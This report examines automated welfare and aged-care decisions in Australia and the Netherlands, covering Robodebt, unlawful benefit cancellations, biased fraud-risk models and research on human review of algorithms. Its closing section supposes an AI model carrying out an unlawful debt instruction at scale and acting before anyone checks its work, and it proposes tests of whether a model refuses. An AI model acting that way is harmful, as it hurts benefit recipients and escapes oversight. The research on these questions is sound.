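The dispute over aged care is about a system already in use. When older Australians apply for help at home, an assessor records their needs in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm determines the result. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported that assessors cannot change the result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate.

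The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes how this can affect a household. The petitioner's partner has a brain tumour and needs physiotherapy to keep walking. Under the old system, the partner was on the third of four levels of support. After a reassessment, the algorithm put them on the third of eight, which the petitioner says provides a fraction of the help. Citing emails released under freedom of information law, the petition also says officials warned the minister, Sam Rae, three days before the rollout that assessors would not be able to overrule the tool.

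Official bodies as well as campaigners now criticise Australia's aged care assessment tool. On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee then called for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm. The committee found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care and pushing vulnerable people into hospital.

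The government has so far responded with a review for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to begin in January 2027. The review would help some people, but it would leave the algorithm's wrong results in place for everyone whose circumstances are not exceptional. The petition says that the Senate has already passed a bill to restore human decisions and that the government is blocking it in the lower house.

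Letting staff override an algorithm would not guarantee good decisions. Dutch reviewers had that power, and they still applied a harsh rule to families without being told the reasons for the families' scores. Aged-care assessors are in a better position to use an override well, because they have met the person and can say what the algorithm missed.

### The return of automated welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment and some other benefits who miss compulsory tasks, such as job searches and appointments. About a million people must do these tasks, according to the Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group quoted in The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). A largely automated system runs the framework. People collect demerits for missed tasks. Those who reach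 the final stage lose one week's payment for the next failure and two weeks' for the one after. A further failure cancels the payment, and they must wait four weeks to reapply.

Until 2022 the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials a choice, so that they could consider the person's circumstances first, but nobody changed the software to match. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the system kept cancelling payments automatically, and that 964 people lost their income support unlawfully before the department paused these cancellations in July 2024. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reported that staff had not exercised the new discretion either. That is probably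 the best Australian evidence for the claim about deference, although the staff may not have known that they had a choice.

Some welfare advocates called the affair "Robodebt 2.0", though the error arose differently. Robodebt's formula never had a legal basis, whereas here the software no longer matched the law after parliament changed it. The agencies' response was more similar to Robodebt, as the Ombudsman found that they were slow to pause the cancellations even after identifying them as unlawful.

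The department found a separate fault in September 2024. People whose payments are on hold may lose them altogether unless they get back in touch with employment services or give a valid reason for missing a task within four weeks. Since December 2020, the system had been calculating those four weeks from the wrong dates. The department paused these cancellations as well.

They resumed on 26 October 2026, along with the suspension of payments to people who turn down suitable work. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the head of the department, Simon Duggan (2026), had promised to restart penalties only once he was satisfied that the decisions and the software complied with the law. The department says it has corrected the dates. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*,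 its notices now explain what people must do and by when, and how to ask for a review. These changes address complaints about unexplained letters and faulty calculations, which people also made about Robodebt.

Welfare groups wanted the government to abolish the framework. Their joint statement, the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), said the department had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause. Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, cited Robodebt and objected that the department was restarting penalties without the digital safeguards that a 2022 law had required it to set out. Those safeguards were still in draft when the penalties resumed.

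The two sides also describe the resumed cancellations differently. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) says the rules allow the system to cancel payments without human oversight. Duggan referred to better guidance for "decision-makers", which suggests that people have some part in it, but the department's public explanation does not specify whether an official approves each cancellation.

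The penalties for persistent failures, which led to the 964 unlawful cancellations, remain on hold. DEWR expects to resume them in early 2027, and the government has promised to involve people in key parts of the penalty decisions.

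## The reply that law and politics were to blame, and the questions that divide the two sides

Defenders of automated government mostly accept that Robodebt and the Dutch recoveries did great harm, but disagree with the critics about the cause. Some say the technology was incidental, because people chose the unlawful formula and the harsh recovery rule. Others agree that automation made the harm worse but want governments to keep using it under stricter rules.

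### The case that the technology was incidental

Anton van den Hengel, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Adelaide, told the legal magazine LSJ that Robodebt contained no AI and that the government had used "just computers" to automate "a really bad decision". He is right about the software, though public discussion often left this unclear. When the Royal Commission reported, RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quoted two of the university's researchers. Dana McKay called the scheme a misuse of AI decision-making. Nataliya Ilyushina said "it is not the machine that failed" and blamed people for giving it a task beyond its abilities.

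The best evidence for this view predates the online system. In 2014 officials had legal advice against averaging, and they left averaging out of the proposal that went to cabinet. A department that hired thousands of clerks to apply the same formula would have raised the same wrong debts. Most of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also concern people. For example, the commission wanted every new budget proposal to state whether it needed a change in the law, and to include any legal advice on that question.

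The Dutch parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, held parliament and the administrative courts responsible alongside the tax authority. The argument is strong in the Dutch case because all-or-nothing recovery did not depend on the risk-classification model. A family with a €200 gap would still have owed €12,000 if an inspector had chosen it at random. In Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a city spokesperson makes a similar complaint about a different benefit, saying the national welfare system "obliges municipalities to punish".

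But van den Hengel also argues that automation amplifies human decisions, which concedes the critics' best-supported claim. A government that sometimes makes bad decisions has reason to be careful about amplifying them. The objection that no AI was involved doesn't apply to the Dutch case, where a machine-learning model selected some of the victims.

### Automation with safeguards

The Royal Commission asked the government to consider regulating automation, not to stop using it. Recommendation 17.1 was to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain on their websites in plain language how the process works, and outside experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated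 decisions, including for fairness and bias.

The government accepted both in November 2023. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), it mostly promised to consider changes, as the Commission had asked, so accepting committed it to little. Consultations followed in 2024 and early 2025. In January 2026 the information commissioner's office published a study of 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

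In July 2026 the government listed a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies among its AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge, according to a statement from the Attorney-General's Department. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, responded that the priorities were mostly old initiatives that the government had neglected for months or years. His criticism is fair in this case, since the recommendation for the framework was three years old.

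Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation to decide an outcome, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) adds a human override for high-risk decisions and a right to a fast review. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) also lists compulsory risk assessments and a general ban, with exceptions, on automating discretionary judgements.

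The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports a speech in which Chaney said automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than a person alone. The government is unlikely to support her bill because it is working on its own framework. By late November, OPAX had recorded no progress on the bill since the day she introduced it.

Publishing the business rules would probably have been the best safeguard against Robodebt, because any welfare lawyer could then have compared the formula with the statute in 2016. An audit body might have helped less, since the Ombudsman did examine the scheme and officials misled him. The Royal Commission therefore also recommended a legal duty on department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

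Safeguards may not gain the trust of the people they protect. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. High-risk systems must meet requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. For benefits systems, these requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The law that delayed them took effect days before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

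The Act would probably have covered the Dutch model but probably not Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. Chaney's bill avoids this gap by regulating automation of any kind.

### Would the harm have happened without automation?

In Australia, staff were already averaging incomes by hand in 2015, so the error could be made without a computer. But the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet counts about 1.15 million reviews under the online system and its two successors, which would have taken more than 57 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year.

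This comparison makes the critics' case look somewhat stronger than it is. Officers used to work slowly because they investigated each file properly, and they would have worked faster if they had simply averaged incomes. But the department would still have had to pay them, and the plan was appealing because it saved money. Without automation, some people would still have received wrong debts, but almost certainly far fewer.

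The Dutch evidence favours the view that law and politics were to blame. Staff ran the investigations of childcare agencies, and a crude check for large claims led to much the same treatment as the learned model did. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal, but in the technical account of its Rotterdam investigation the newsroom says the extent of the model's role "remains unclear". The second description fits the record better, since the model selected only about 5,500 of the recognised victims.

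Better records could largely settle this question. For Australia, researchers would need to know how many files each officer finished per week in the manual program of 2015–16. Multiplying that rate by the number of staff the department could afford would give a rough ceiling on the debts it could have raised by hand. For the Netherlands, they would need to know why an official first opened each recognised victim's file. Some of that information may already be in the individual assessments that the redress programme has nearly finished.

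### Would human checks have stopped it?

Many people were in a position to stop the two schemes, including lawyers, senior officials and the judges of the Dutch Council of State, but for years most of them failed to. Adding staff to the Robodebt process did not help much. About four in five of its 1.15 million reviews came from early 2017 onwards, after the minister had ordered a manual step that left the formula unchanged.

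The checks that eventually worked came from outside the agencies. The Amato orders and the Council of State's reversal, both in late 2019, were much harder to ignore than the Australian tribunal's unpublished rulings in individual cases, because they were public and addressed the rule itself. This supports the critics' demand for independent review more than the idea that a human reviewer inside the agency is enough.

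Experiments on such reviewers are mostly discouraging:

- Green and Chen (2019) gave participants a pretrial case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and that in some conditions it widened racial disparities.
- Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).
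- In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair.
- Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

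The last result suggests that telling the Dutch reviewers why a claim had scored highly might not have been enough for them to catch the model's mistakes.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a field trial in American child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised 4,681 cases in which social workers had to decide whether to investigate a report about a child. For one group of cases, the workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely the child was to enter foster care. Children in that group had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the workers investigated no more families overall.

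The workers discussed each case in teams of about five, drew on information the algorithm lacked, and were free to disregard its score. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool directed attention to changes in a family's circumstances. Benefits reviewers with long queues usually work in much worse conditions.

The trial compared staff who had the algorithm with staff who didn't, so it measured whether the tool helped them but not how many of its mistakes they caught. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse alone, but they could not test this because a trial without human decisions was legally and practically impossible.

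A benefits agency could run a more direct test by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' work, with no consequences for real claimants. It could vary the time allowed for each file and what reviewers can see, then count how many of the planted errors they correct. This test would not show how senior officials react to unwelcome legal advice, and that reaction was the bigger failure in Australia. Researchers could study it by measuring how long agencies take to change a rule after a tribunal rejects it.

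### What happened in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Two Dutch cities have tested whether a machine-learning model can fairly select welfare recipients for checks. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used one to rank its roughly 30,000 recipients by their risk of breaking the rules and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective comments.

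Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data. To isolate the effect of one trait, the reporters made two copies of the data that differed only in that trait and ran both through the model. The model was about 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch, and 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. When the reporters changed several traits together, it flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men.

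The model was also not very good at finding rule-breakers. By the city's own evaluation, it was only 50 per cent more accurate than picking people at random. Age was its most important input, yet the training data contained just 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The reporters lacked data on who had broken the rules, so they could not tell whether higher-scoring groups broke them more often. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It had suspended the model in 2021 after its own tests showed bias that the city could not remove.

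Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications. It used 15 inputs and excluded nationality, gender and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It consulted outside experts and also a council of welfare recipients and advocates, which told the city to stop.

The city called the model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of every group. Lighthouse Reports also calculated other measures for the original version:

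| | Without Dutch citizenship | Dutch citizens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's test) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was harsher on people without Dutch citizenship on the first three measures, and harsher on Dutch citizens on the last. If one group does need investigating more often, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. Choosing between the measures is a political decision about who should bear the consequences of mistakes.

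The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the past cases the model learned from. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the opposite for applications that had not needed it. In tests, this almost eliminated the gap.

In 2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and bias returned in the other direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation, although the city had aimed to send fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

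Published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so comparisons with human performance are uncertain. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers even though its earlier tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant quoted in the Pulitzer Center article, asks why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, replies that the whole idea was bad and that no bias test could fix it.

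Amsterdam's experience partly supports those who favour safeguards. The city measured the harm and stopped within months, which neither national government managed. But it followed nearly all the standard advice and still did not get a fair or useful model. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. If so, small pilots that could really be cancelled are worth more than assurances before launch.

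### Does the lesson carry over to advanced AI?

The Rotterdam and Amsterdam models predicted whom to check. Robodebt's wrong debts arose at a later step, when the system worked out what each person owed. An advanced language model could instead request payslips from employers, read them, apply the statute fortnight by fortnight and explain the result. The student in the earlier example would owe nothing once the system had her actual pay for each fortnight.

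If an agency could use a model to investigate each file properly at low cost, it would have less reason to average incomes or make recipients find old records. It could also check everyone instead of guessing who posed a risk, though many people would find that intrusive even if the calculations were correct.

The Australian department already had the legal power to demand salary records and chose not to use it. A capable model working for the same managers could carry out an unlawful instruction on a larger scale than Robodebt did, writing a persuasive letter to each recipient and contesting every appeal. Having fewer staff to object may matter less than critics suppose, since the compliance officer Colleen Taylor's warnings did not stop Robodebt, though they gave the Royal Commission evidence.

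Such a system would also be harder to supervise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the usual models of human oversight assume software that gives a person a single output. An AI agent might gather evidence, make a decision and send a letter before anyone checked its work. If a person has to approve each decision, approval tends to become rubber-stamping as the volume grows. Outside bodies are also under more strain. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

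Old Robodebt files would make a good test of both possibilities. Researchers could give a model closed cases for which payslips exist and compare its answers with careful hand calculations. They could then add the 2014 legal advice to the file, instruct the same model to average the income, and count how often it raised a debt, refused or alerted somebody. They would need to repeat the test on the system the agency runs, because managers can change a model's instructions after it has passed.
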